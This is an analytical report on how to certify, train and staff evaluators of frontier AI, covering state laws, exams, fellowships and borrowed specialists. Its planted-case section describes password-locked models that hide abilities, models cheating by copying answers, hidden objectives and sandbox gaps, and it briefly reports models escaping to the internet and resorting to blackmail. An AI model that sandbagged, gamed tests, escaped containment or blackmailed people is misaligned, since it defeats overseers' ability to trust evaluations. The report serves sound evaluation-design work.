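California's law on IVOs gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The law sets no deadline for organisations to obtain the designation, although Kalkar and colleagues describe 2028 as one. The agency has to consider whether an applicant employs people with "sufficient technical expertise", a phrase the law doesn't define. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. This avoids writing a method into law that will soon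 be obsolete, but the agency needs staff who can recognise a weak elicitation plan, and such people are scarce. The agency must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the companies will have some say over who is fit to assess them.

An earlier version of the bill would have made certification far more valuable to developers. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it, so companies have less reason to look for a lenient IVO.

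California's other law, AB 1405, is stricter in form. From January 1, 2029, it will prohibit unregistered people from offering, selling or conducting a covered AI audit, which SB 813 defines as an audit of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. This resembles a licence, but the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) mentions no exam or minimum qualification. Auditors must provide information about themselves, pay a fee and follow rules on independence, and the public can report misconduct. The register should help to exclude dishonest auditors, but it would not exclude honest but incompetent ones.

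Lawmakers also relaxed the rules on changing jobs. An earlier version barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit. The weaker rule makes it easier to recruit auditors from AI companies, but auditors can hope for a later job with the company they are assessing.

Licensed accountants and accounting firms can avoid some of the reporting and independence requirements, presumably because another state board already regulates them. This makes it easier for accounting firms to enter the market than for a research non-profit. Fees could be another obstacle. Officials expected an earlier version of the register to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If fees from 200 auditors covered the full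 cost, each would pay $25,000 to $50,000 a year, which a large consultancy could easily afford but a university group might not.

In a press release from Fathom, which promotes IVOs, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University described the model behind Connecticut's pilot as one in which the government sets the safety outcomes and licensed experts verify them. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), however, each applicant proposes which risks to cover, what level of each is acceptable and how to measure it. The state's consumer protection department then decides whether to approve the applicant. An IVO could therefore make its own work easier by proposing a lenient limit, unless the department has staff who can recognise that it is too lenient.

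Connecticut is unusual in tying an IVO's status to what happens after it verifies a model. The state can revoke the IVO's approval if the model causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to guard against and that harm reflects a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. This should work reasonably well for common harms such as privacy breaches. It is a weak check on tests for catastrophic risks, because a careless evaluator could approve dangerous models for years before anything happened. The section creating the pilot takes effect in October 2027, and the state has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, after at most 15 months.

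The UK has started with individuals. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) covers AI assurance, a broad field that includes bias checks and governance as well as technical testing and employs an estimated 12,500 people there. The government considered certifying these people, certifying their processes, and accrediting their firms. It thought certifying or registering people had the most potential in the near term, but that setting up a regulated profession immediately might be premature.

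The government objected to certifying processes mainly because experts don't yet agree on the best ones and because certification is slow. A method for testing frontier AI systems could be obsolete before it was certified. For comparison, the government cited the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, which takes six months to a year on average and which many firms avoid because of the cost.

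In June 2026, the government and its partners launched a consortium to build the profession, chaired by BCS, the professional body for IT. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists the consortium's first-year tasks as a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and an inventory of the information assurers need from their clients. A certificate would come later, probably for AI auditing first, so one is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

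### What existing certificates test

Existing certificates in AI governance, auditing and security cover only parts of an evaluator's job. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional, a multiple-choice exam on AI law, risk management and how organisations oversee the AI they build or buy. People who pass should know which rules apply to software that screens job applicants, but they don't have to test any such software.

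ISACA, an association for IT auditors, offers the Advanced in AI Audit certification to people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. Its exam is also multiple-choice and covers governance, the operation of AI systems and audit techniques. This makes it more relevant to reviewing a company's records and controls than to testing its models.

Security training companies have introduced practical exams in attacking AI. The SecOps Group's Certified AI/ML Pentester, for example, requires candidates to break into applications built on language models, using techniques such as prompt injection (slipping the model instructions it should not follow). This is the closest of the three to red-teaming. But candidates exploit flaws the examiner planted, whereas an evaluator may have to find out whether an unreleased model can do something its developer hasn't noticed.

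None of these exams requires candidates to bring out a dangerous ability that a model doesn't readily show, decide how to score runs in which it cheated, or find the gap in a company's safety argument. The UK government found in 2025 that the quality of existing certificates in AI assurance was hard to establish, and that no organisation accredited by the national accreditation service, UKAS, issued any of them.

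### Proposals for accreditation

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme specifically for auditors of frontier AI. Its basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then add endorsements in specialties such as capability evaluation, information security or biosecurity, much as a pilot qualifies to fly particular types of aircraft. Organisations could earn accreditation based on their certified staff and quality-control systems.

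People without accreditation could still take part in audits in limited roles, such as technical analysis. This is a sensible answer to the National Research Council's concern about barriers to entry, because a gifted self-taught red-teamer could start work at once under supervision. The endorsements also avoid treating biologists and security engineers as one occupation. But each specialty would need its own exam and examiners. If 150 people were divided evenly among six specialties, each specialty would have 25 people to write, mark and sit its exam.

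Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit US listed companies. It would be a non-profit that set standards, inspected auditors, and could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. The government would approve its standards. As a private body, it could pay more than the civil service. Several governments could appoint its board, with many members from outside AI and auditing, so that no single government or industry controlled it. Creating it would probably require legislation, so in the meantime Brundage and colleagues propose that AI companies, insurers and philanthropists pay for public reviews of audit quality.

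Some of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might seek this accreditation. They know the work better than almost anyone, but established firms in any trade benefit from rules that make it harder for competitors to enter, which is a good reason to have outsiders on the board.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a credential called the Certified Evaluation Professional, modelled on the IAPP's AI governance certificate, with regular renewal and specialisms by sector or region. That certificate isn't an encouraging model because it tests what people know about governance, but Kalkar and colleagues also want candidates to prove their skills in practice. Experienced evaluators would have to show that they can design an evaluation, apply a method, interpret the results and recognise when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion.

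An IVO's designation would depend on its staff keeping their certificates up to date. This is stricter than the proposal from Brundage and colleagues. It would be risky if governments adopted it before the exam had been shown to work, because a bad exam could then shut down good organisations. Kalkar and colleagues partly avoid this problem by phasing in the requirements. They acknowledge that the criteria and institutions for certifying evaluators don't exist yet, and propose that governments start by checking expertise and quality control.

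### Testing evaluators with planted cases

Forensic laboratories check their analysts through proficiency testing, in which analysts examine samples whose correct answers the tester already knows. Kalkar and colleagues recommend the same for AI evaluators. Where possible, the tester would hide the test cases in routine work, because people tend to be more careful when they know they are being tested.

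Suppose an outside provider wants to check a team that reads transcripts of model runs and flags any in which the model cheated. The provider collects 20 transcripts of honest runs and alters ten so that the model copies the expected answer from a hidden file. Two experts who haven't seen the answer key read all 20 to confirm that the cheating is detectable and that the unaltered runs contain none. The provider then sends the transcripts to a manager outside the team, who mixes them into the next ordinary batch with the usual file names and deadline.

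The team reports its findings as it would for any other batch. The provider compares them with the key and counts the cheating runs the team missed and the honest runs it wrongly flagged. Both counts matter, because a team could avoid missing any cheating by flagging every transcript. The provider then tells the team which cases it planted, so that those cases stay out of the client's results and the team can learn from its mistakes.

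A perfect score on ten cases shows only, with 95% confidence, that someone misses no more than about 26% of cheats. A person with that miss rate would still catch all ten about one time in twenty, since 0.74^10 ≈ 0.05. With 30 cases, the limit falls to about 10%. It is practical to plant that many transcripts, but not that many whole models.

To test elicitation, the provider would need to plant a model that hides what it can do. Researchers know how to train a model to answer chemistry questions badly unless the prompt contains a particular password. The provider measures the model's real ability with the password, then gives the model to the evaluators without it. Their result is easy to score:

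share of hidden ability recovered = (evaluators' score − score when locked) ÷ (true score − score when locked)

If the model answers 70% of the questions correctly with the password and 20% without it, its hidden ability is worth 50 percentage points. Evaluators who raise the score to 60% without the password have recovered 40 of those points, or 80%. The questions can be harmless, because the test measures whether the evaluators can find a hidden ability.

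Anthropic ran a similar exercise in 2025, although the participants knew they were taking part. It trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to investigate it. Three teams found the objective. The fourth did not, but it had less access to the model and its training data, so a poor result in such a test may reflect limited access more than a lack of skill.

A planted case could also test containment. The provider would leave one gap in a sandbox, leading only to a dummy server that the provider controls, and see whether the evaluators found the gap before they started the model. This would directly test for what went wrong in the exercises in which Claude reached the internet.

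A planted model is harder to keep secret than a planted transcript. Evaluators usually know which company's model they are testing and can compare it with the company's other products. The most realistic way to deceive them would need the developer's help. OpenAI, for example, gave METR more than one version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and a developer could include an altered version in such a set if an oversight body asked. But the developer would then know the answer to a test of its own evaluators, and might pass it on to those it liked.

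False alarms are another problem. The provider can be sure that a model has the ability it planted, but not that the model has no others. If the evaluators report a dangerous ability that isn't in the answer key, they may have made a mistake or discovered something real. This is less of a problem with transcripts, because experts can read a short one in full.

Evaluators could also do well on planted cases while using methods that fail on real ones. Kalkar and colleagues argue more generally that applying a method correctly does not show that the method supports the conclusion. For example, an evaluator who can unlock password-protected models might still be fooled by a model that has learned to do badly whenever it recognises a test. Providers would therefore need to vary how their models hide things, and regularly check that the variations resemble what evaluators meet in practice.

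### How penetration testing does it

Penetration testers in the UK have long worked under schemes that both certify people and approve companies. CREST, a non-profit founded in 2006, sets exams for testers and separately accredits the companies that employ them. The National Cyber Security Centre, a government body, runs a scheme called CHECK, which approves companies to test the systems of government departments and other important public bodies. CHECK has relied on outside exam bodies, including CREST, to assess the testers.

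CHECK requires only team leaders, not team members, to hold the more advanced qualification. AI evaluation could do the same, so that a small number of highly qualified people could cover more audits. If mandatory audits needed 60 evaluators in teams of five, requiring an advanced certificate only for team leaders would reduce the number of certificates needed from 60 to 12. The other 48 evaluators could learn on the job.

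These schemes also show the risk of leaks when a lot depends on an exam. In August 2020, someone posted documents on the code-sharing site GitHub that included notes on CREST's exams and appeared to come from NCC Group, one of the largest testing companies in the UK. The leak raised the question of whether some candidates had known the exam content in advance, and CREST opened an investigation.

Even without cheating, the incentives were poor. A company needs certified staff to win work, so it benefits from teaching them what is in the exam. Candidates remember the tasks they have just done. Practical tasks are expensive to write, so exam bodies are tempted to reuse them, and each reuse makes the notes of earlier candidates more useful. Making an exam practical, as the CSIS commission wanted, does not solve this problem and may make it worse, since a bank of a thousand multiple-choice questions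 is harder to pass on than a few simulated networks.

An exam for AI evaluators would be even more exposed to leaks. Most candidates would come from a few organisations whose staff know one another, and there might be only a few dozen candidates a year to share the cost of writing new tasks. Planted cases would also leak if a provider used the same altered model twice.

### Certifying people, accrediting organisations or inspecting the work

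A certificate belongs to the person who earned it, so it can help someone without a PhD or a well-known employer get a first job. A small firm with two certified evaluators can also use their certificates to show clients that it is competent. The UK government had benefits like these in mind when it chose to start with individuals. But a certificate records what someone could do on the day of the exam, and nobody has shown that any existing certificate predicts good AI evaluation.

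Accrediting organisations makes more sense for anything that no individual controls. An accreditor can check whether a tester seals its test environments, protects a developer's secrets, keeps proper records and stops its staff from evaluating companies whose shares they own. Several of the failures of 2026 were of this kind. Kalkar and colleagues would also limit each designation to particular types of work, so that an IVO approved to evaluate AI tutors could not also test hacking abilities.

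Accreditation tends to favour a large consultancy over a group of six researchers, because the consultancy already has a compliance department. Kalkar and colleagues would let small IVOs rely on detailed protocols and declarations of interest instead. An accreditor may also spend most of its time on paperwork, since it is easier to confirm that a procedure exists than that it works. UKAS, for instance, accredits bodies that certify companies' AI management systems, meaning the policies and processes they use to manage their AI. UKAS, the certifiers and the companies could all do their jobs properly without anyone having tried to break a model's safeguards.

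Inspecting finished work comes closest to measuring what the public needs from evaluators. It also creates the lowest barrier to entry, since a newcomer can start work and be judged on the results. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the oversight body examine some evaluations at random, along with those that matter most and those that attract credible complaints. It would accept each one, accept it with corrections or find it seriously deficient. An IVO that drew unsupported conclusions would have to repeat the analysis or do more tests at its own expense. One with serious or repeated failures could not take on new work until the body had reviewed its designation.

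An inspector who only reads the file will catch conclusions that don't follow from the evidence, but will probably miss an ability that the evaluators failed to elicit, because a weak search can produce as tidy a report as a thorough one. Brundage and colleagues suggest a stronger check, in which a second auditor with the same access repeats the audit. If the original audits needed 60 evaluators, repeating one in ten would take six more. The developer would also have to give access to its systems twice. And if both auditors have the same training and friends, they may miss the same things.

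Inspection also comes late. If a report wrongly clears a model for release, an inspector may not find the mistake until millions of people are using it, and no later correction would help if a model had already got onto the internet during a test. Governments therefore have good reason to demand secure test environments and checks on conflicts of interest before an organisation starts work, even if they rely mainly on inspections and planted cases to judge its technical skill.

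All of this depends on having inspectors about as good as the evaluators they inspect. The PCAOB can recruit from a large accounting profession, but an equivalent for AI would have to recruit from the same small group as METR, the government institutes and the AI companies. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, it could not carry out evaluations itself, so in the short run every inspector it hired would probably leave the field with one fewer evaluator.

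## Training new evaluators

In 2025 and 2026, newcomers could enter AI evaluation through mentored research fellowships, a short technical course or a new university diploma. The programmes that publish figures turned away more than nine in ten applicants, so there is no lack of interest.

### Fellowships, a course and a diploma

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a fellowship that pairs newcomers with working researchers for a 12-week project. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 2,210 applications for summer 2026 and about 120 offers. AI models screened the applicants and scored them on research skill, technical execution and soft skills. About 600 applicants reached the final stage, in which mentors ranked those who had applied to work with them.

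According to MATS, each fellow received a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and travel. Mentors came from METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, among others, so a fellowship can be a way into a government institute. Promising fellows can apply for 6 to 12 more months of funding, and MATS's *Autumn 2026* gives a recent success rate of roughly 80%. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, a much wider field than evaluation.

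Anthropic's fellowship began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people and has since taken more than 200. Fellows spend four months on a research question that an Anthropic mentor proposed. In one project, fellows put 16 models in simulated companies to see whether the models would resort to harmful behaviour such as blackmail. Other fellows do work unrelated to evaluation, and USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks in economics and in the performance of machine-learning systems. University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* lists a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. Over four months, that comes to about $125,000 per fellow, excluding the mentor's time.

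More than 65% of fellows have published work from the programme, and more than 35% of past fellows have joined Anthropic full-time. If 35% of 200 fellows had joined, Anthropic would have gained 70 people, nearly three times METR's technical staff. Anthropic says it has also supported many fellows who went on to safety work elsewhere. But a fellow who joins Anthropic can't be an outside evaluator, and a strict conflict-of-interest rule might bar even former fellows from auditing the company.

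ARENA is a five-week course in London that teaches technical skills. It received 571 applications for May and June 2026, and 27 people started. In the week on evaluation, they wrote threat models, generated test questions with a language model, built AI agents and practised with Inspect, the UK institute's software for running tests. On average, they rated their ability in evaluation at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.3 after it, but self-ratings are weak evidence that participants would notice a model cheating.

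The participants thought they could have learned the evaluation material alone in 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and error). Some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. This judgment matters more than knowing the software and is probably harder to learn alone.

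Six of the 26 people who finished the course had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but all six had secured them before it began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which came through the course and the shared office that hosts it.

The International Programme on AI Evaluation is the closest thing to a degree in the subject. It ran from February to May 2026 and accepted 40 of more than 600 applicants, according to *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation*, an account by a doctoral student who took part (Mason-Williams, 2026). *The world's first academic programme dedicated to AI Evaluation* lists 90 hours of online work, 20 hours of practical courses and a 40-hour week in Valencia. Participants studied red-teaming, experimental method and regulation, then designed and ran an original evaluation in small teams. They earned a diploma worth 15 European credits, a quarter of a year's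 full-time study.

*International Programme on AI Evaluations* argues that academic credentials could make evaluators more credible to decision-makers, and describes a plan to turn the pilot into a full master's degree. It is too early to tell whether the graduates will become evaluators.

| Programme | Intake | Share of applicants | Length | Published cost per person | Where people went |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
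| MATS, summer 2026 | about 120 | 5% | 12 weeks, plus extensions | $27,000, plus housing, meals and travel | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in the wider field |
| Anthropic Fellows | more than 200 since early 2025 | no figure | 4 months | about $125,000 | more than 35% joined Anthropic |
| ARENA, summer 2026 | 27 | 5% | 5 weeks | no figure | 6 of 26 had jobs arranged beforehand |
| International Programme on AI Evaluation, 2026 | 40 | under 7% | 4 months, part-time | no figure (free to participants) | no figure |

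A programme that accepts one applicant in twenty will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. In MATS's 2025 survey of 123 alumni, 32 credited the fellowship with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with giving them professional contacts and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Successful alumni were probably more likely to answer. Even so, much of the benefit seems to come from vouching for able people and introducing them to employers. MATS could find out how much the training itself adds by tracking applicants who just missed an offer and comparing them with fellows who just got one.

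### Why mentors limit the numbers

MATS had 100 mentors for its 120 fellows in summer 2026. Applications had risen by about 70% since the previous cohort, but a rise in applications doesn't increase the supply of mentors. A good mentor has to suggest a question that someone can answer in three months, notice when a promising result is a mistake, and criticise drafts, usually alongside a full-time research job. Few people could do that for ten fellows at once. The people best suited to training evaluators would otherwise be running evaluations themselves.

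A shortage of mentors may not be the only limit. About 480 of the 600 finalists got no offer, and some of them may not have been good enough. But a three-month fellowship in Cape Town also turned away most applicants. It took 10 fellows, about one in a hundred of those who applied, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

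MATS employs research managers to do some of the work that would otherwise fall to mentors. It tells applicants that these managers hold regular check-ins, help with stalled projects and comment on research plans. Courses need fewer teachers. A handful of teaching assistants taught all of ARENA's participants, but the material mostly had known answers, while a mentor has to judge research whose answer nobody knows yet.

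### How fast the field can grow

A simple model shows how much supervision matters:

next year's evaluators = current evaluators × (1 − share who leave) + trainees × share who join

The number of trainees can't exceed the number of supervisors multiplied by how many trainees each can take.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the field has 200 evaluators and 15% leave each year. If 40 of the 200 each train two people in a year and half of the trainees join the field, 30 evaluators leave and 40 join. Training 80 people therefore grows the field by 10, to 210.

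The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row. The final column assumes that supervisors remain the same share of the field as it grows.

| Change | Evaluators next year | Years for the field to double |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 210 | 14 |
| Twice as many applicants | 210 | 14 |
| 10% leave instead of 15% | 220 | 7 |
| 60 supervisors instead of 40 | 230 | 5 |
| Three trainees per supervisor | 230 | 5 |
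| Three-quarters of trainees join | 230 | 5 |
| 10% leave, three trainees each, three-quarters join | 270 | 2 |

Doubling the number of applicants doesn't raise growth here because the supervisors are already fully occupied. Increasing the number of recruits by half, by any of the three routes, raises growth most. Of the three, getting more trainees to join probably takes the least extra work, since the supervisors have already trained them. An evaluation organisation could recruit more of them by making job offers before a fellowship ends.

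Keeping people matters more over a longer period. If the number of supervisors stayed at 40, the field would stop growing at about 267 people, when the 15% who leave each year would equal the 40 who join. Cutting the departure rate to 10% would raise that limit to 400, and so would increasing the number of recruits by half. Supervisors are the most important people to keep, because the field also loses one recruit a year for each supervisor who leaves.

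Training also reduces how much evaluation the field can do in the meantime. If each trainee took up a fifth of a supervisor's time, 40 supervisors with two trainees each would lose 40% of their working hours, equivalent to 16 full-time evaluators. The trainees would do some useful work, but an organisation with an audit due in three months would still be tempted to stop taking on trainees.

### What happened to cybersecurity graduates

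The US government has been paying to train cybersecurity staff for 25 years, on a larger scale than anyone has tried for AI evaluation. Its CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (SFS) programme funds up to three years of study. Recipients must then work in cybersecurity, mostly for the government, for at least as long as they held the scholarship. The National Science Foundation's *2025 SFS Biennial Report* (2026) counts 6,146 students since 2001 and 5,341 graduates by October 2025. MeriTalk reported that the programme had awarded $621 million to about 4,700 people by 2022. That is roughly $132,000 each, about the cost of four months as an Anthropic fellow.

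For most of its history, nearly all of the programme's graduates found jobs. NSF reports a placement rate of 95.3%, and about 81% of graduates who first found work between 2015 and October 2025 did so within six months. In a survey, 72% of supervisors rated graduates above comparable colleagues, although supervisors' ratings are an unreliable guide to competence.

It is harder to tell how long graduates stay in government. Among 440 who had completed their service one to eight years earlier, 48% had spent less than three years in their first post, including any who moved to a different job with the same employer. GAO, the US government's audit office, found in 2022 that recipients documented their employment only at the beginning and end of their service, although the law required it every year.

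In 2025, the government stopped hiring many of the people it had paid to train. CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them* reported that agencies had withdrawn job and internship offers because of hiring freezes and budget cuts. Graduates who can't find a qualifying job within 18 months may have to repay their scholarships, often more than $100,000. Over 200 students organised to seek a solution. The National Security Agency, which had hired more CyberCorps graduates than any other employer, was under a hiring freeze, according to a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office. Officials moved to defer the deadlines, and MeriTalk's *OPM, NSF Defer Job Obligations for CyberCorps Graduates Amid Shutdown* reported that they had not yet required anyone to repay.

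CyberCorps scholars still had trouble finding federal jobs in 2026. Route Fifty's *CISA opens 100 applications for CyberCorps students* (2025) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had announced 100 internships in December, but the agency cancelled its summer programme in the spring because of a lapse in funding, according to CyberScoop. In May, officials suspended the target of placing 70% of graduates in federal jobs, which they admitted was not viable in the near term. *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (Kupor, 2026) listed 549 vetted CyberCorps scholars available for agencies to hire in June. This backlog is hard to see in the 95.3% placement rate, which covers every graduate since CyberCorps began. That rate implies only about 250 graduates without a placement, though the 549 may include scholars who were still studying.

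In the model above, halving the share of trainees who join would shrink the field from 200 to 190, however good the training was. A scholarship for AI evaluators should therefore start with funded jobs. In *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans*, Kupor (2026) has since told agencies to reserve posts and budget for technology staff, including CyberCorps graduates. In its early years, CyberCorps released graduates from their service obligation if no federal job was available, which was fairer than threatening them with debt. An AI programme could also let people complete their service at independent evaluation organisations, so that a government hiring freeze wouldn't prevent them from meeting their obligation.

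Training evaluators through degrees is a slow way to respond to a field that changes every year, even when jobs are waiting for graduates. Nextgov/FCW's *US imposes AI skills requirement on CyberCorps pipeline* (2026) quotes an official email warning that current students would be unemployable in two to three years without substantial AI skills. Security clearance adds delay. After interviewing academics who run the scholarships, CSET recommended starting the clearance process before graduation so that agencies would lose fewer graduates to private companies.

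The National Centers of Academic Excellence in Cybersecurity work through colleges instead of funding individual students. Government agencies set curriculum standards and designate the colleges that meet them. In 2024, 12 lead authors from nine institutions finished writing the content for two new programmes, one on securing AI systems and one on using AI in cybersecurity. A shared curriculum would help universities that want to teach AI evaluation, but they would still need lecturers who had evaluated AI systems themselves. A designation also describes the course, not how well its graduates perform.

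Many people want apprenticeships, which let them start work without a degree. In July 2026, the Pentagon closed applications for its cyber apprenticeships early after more than 15,000 people applied (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). This demand is unsurprising when employers advertise so few junior security jobs. US Tech Force, which places engineers in government for two years, had taken on about 500 by November (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). Both schemes are too new for anyone to know how many people will stay.

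### Hiring by work test

METR chooses staff mainly by testing candidates on work tasks. Its *Careers* page lists a coding test, take-home tasks, technical and behavioural interviews, and an in-person trial that usually lasts about two days. Candidates may go through only some of these stages, and METR generally pays them for the work tests and trials. In its March 2026 advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, METR sought people who "reliably notice important but subtle methodological limitations" and can make progress on confusing or badly posed questions.

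This gives people without a prestigious degree a fair chance, and it suggests how to train them. A course that aims to get people hired at METR should give them vague questions and flawed experiments, then have someone experienced criticise their answers. Lectures and software exercises alone would be poor preparation.

Fellowships also give employers more evidence than work tests. Work samples predict job performance only moderately well on average, and two days is a short time to judge a researcher. Anthropic can watch its fellows work for four months before deciding whom to hire. Independent organisations would benefit from doing the same, but each fellow needs a supervisor, and someone experienced also has to write and mark the work tests. METR's advertisement sought team leaders who had hired and developed researchers, so METR seems to have needed trainers as well as researchers.

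### How long it takes to learn the work

Anthropic's fellowship is good evidence that talented generalists can become useful within months. Applicants don't need a doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience. Successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity, and most have published work from a four-month project.

But many of the people who train quickly aren't beginners. Of the 26 who finished ARENA's summer course, 12 had or were working towards doctorates and eight had already worked in AI safety. Anthropic's fellows choose among projects that experienced researchers have proposed, and have a mentor to catch their mistakes. A good paper shows that a newcomer can carry out such a project with help, but it is much weaker evidence that the newcomer could have thought of the project or would have known when to distrust the result. METR needed that kind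 of judgement when it had to decide how to interpret GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

Nobody seems to have measured how long research judgement takes to develop. People usually say it takes years, but years of experience predict performance poorly in other jobs, and judgement may develop slowly partly because evaluators get little feedback. An evaluator who misses a dangerous ability may never find out. Trainees who worked through dozens of planted cases with known answers could find more of their own mistakes in a month than in a year of ordinary evaluations. They would still need practice on problems that nobody had designed for them.

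People disagree partly because they have different jobs in mind. An able software engineer or scientist can probably learn within a few months to build tasks, run tests and read transcripts under supervision. Most people will take much longer to learn to judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion about a new model. A few large fellowships could plausibly supply 48 team members for mandatory audits within a year or two. The 12 experienced leaders would be much harder to find, especially as they would also have to supervise the trainees. Their successors may be even harder to train if AI takes over the junior tasks that people now learn from.

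## Borrowing specialists, company staff, consultants and the public

While their trainees gain experience, evaluation organisations can borrow people who already know part of the job. Biologists can write test questions, hobbyists can attack a chatbot, engineers can leave an AI company and evaluate it, and consultancies can supply whole teams. The people who know frontier systems best tend to have the closest ties to the developers, which is why much of the disagreement about borrowing is over independence.

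### Domain specialists

In 2025, the non-profit SecureBio and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, which relied on virologists at almost every step. Some wrote 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment had failed. Others answered questions from their own specialities, with internet access, and got 22% right on average. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, got 44%. Without the virologists' scores for comparison, o3's score might have looked poor. SecureBio now also evaluates models for Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

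Writing good questions takes several specialists per question. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023, one specialist wrote a question, a second answered and criticised it, the writer revised it, and a third tried the new version. Three skilled people from other fields then attempted it using the internet. Despite typically spending more than half an hour on each question, they got 34% right, compared with 65% for specialists in the subject. The project paid its specialists about $95 an hour on average.

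METR has paid people $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses, to attempt its tasks so that it could measure how long they took. One set of tasks took 563 attempts and more than 1,500 hours. At $100 an hour, 1,500 hours would cost $150,000, less than a third of METR's top salary.

These costs rise as models improve, because the tasks have to get longer. If three people each spend 40 hours on a task, timing it costs $12,000 at the same rate, and timing 100 such tasks costs $1.2 million. People who can take a week away from their jobs are also harder to find than people who can spare an afternoon.

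Specialists make many mistakes when they write test questions. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, offered $500,000 in prizes for good questions. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted 29% of the answers to its text-only questions in chemistry and biology. The exam's team put the figure for those subjects at about 18%. Reviewers didn't have to check the reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes. MMLU, an older and easier test, had errors in about 6.5% of its questions overall, but in 57% of the virology questions that researchers checked.

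Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that leading models got wrong, and this was part of the problem because it raises the share of questions with wrong answers in the key. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them have the wrong answer in the key. If models answer 90% of the 950 sound questions correctly, only 95 sound questions remain. But a model that gives the true answer to a flawed question is marked wrong, so nearly all of the 50 flawed questions remain too, and their share rises from 5% of the submissions to about a third of the test.

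In a test of dangerous knowledge, errors in the answer key make a model look safer than it is. If a fifth of the key is wrong, a model that knows everything will score about 80%, so an evaluator who planned to raise the alarm at 85% would never do so. A second specialist who checks each answer properly is therefore probably more useful than one who writes new questions.

Governments need borrowed specialists as much as anyone. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) points out that regulators can order an evaluation but rarely know enough to set its criteria. It proposes that independent professionals write the criteria and check the judgements of AI graders, so that a few specialists can cover far more answers than they could read themselves.

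Specialists usually need someone else's help to get the model to perform at its best. A virologist can tell whether a protocol would work, but may not know whether better prompts or tools would have produced a better protocol. They may also be testing the wrong version of the model. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access that ordinary users get, so they tested the model with its safeguards on.

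### Specialists in international joint tests

Governments also borrow specialists from one another. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines three joint exercises by an international network of government AI institutes: a pilot in November 2024, a multilingual test in February 2025 and a test of AI agents in July 2025. It records what each of the ten member institutes did, including who designed the tests and who ran the models.

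In every exercise, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the multilingual exercise, Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform and wrote the guide that other institutes used to label the answers. Kenya labelled and analysed the answers in Kiswahili.

Kenya did more in the exercise on agents, which Singapore and the UK led. It built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and only one other institute outside the leadership contributed any new tasks. But the leaders ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with their own tools. Of the four institutes outside the leadership that contributed substantially to the design, only Kenya ran no models.

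Canada had a similar role to Kenya's, so a lack of money may not explain it. Canada translated and labelled material in Cantonese and Farsi and wrote the analyses, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the exercises. Australia ran its own tests in both of the later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran some tests in the exercise on agents. Adan and colleagues worked from published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. The reports also don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models.

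The division of work may have made mistakes harder to catch. In the exercise on agents, AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, and the Kenyans, who were best placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, didn't control the scoring. The study can't show that this arrangement caused the errors, but the pattern is a good reason to have native speakers check an AI grader before anyone relies on its scores.

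Adan and colleagues also examined 12 African evaluation projects. By the study's definition, African teams that designed a project but depended on others for computing or access to models were at most partly independent. This result is partly circular, since the definition includes being able to run and repeat the tests. A more useful finding was that expensive hardware wasn't always the obstacle. A team at two South African universities tested models of sentiment in local languages on its own machines and ordinary cloud services, without outside funding. But buying hardware wouldn't help teams test models that only their developers can run.

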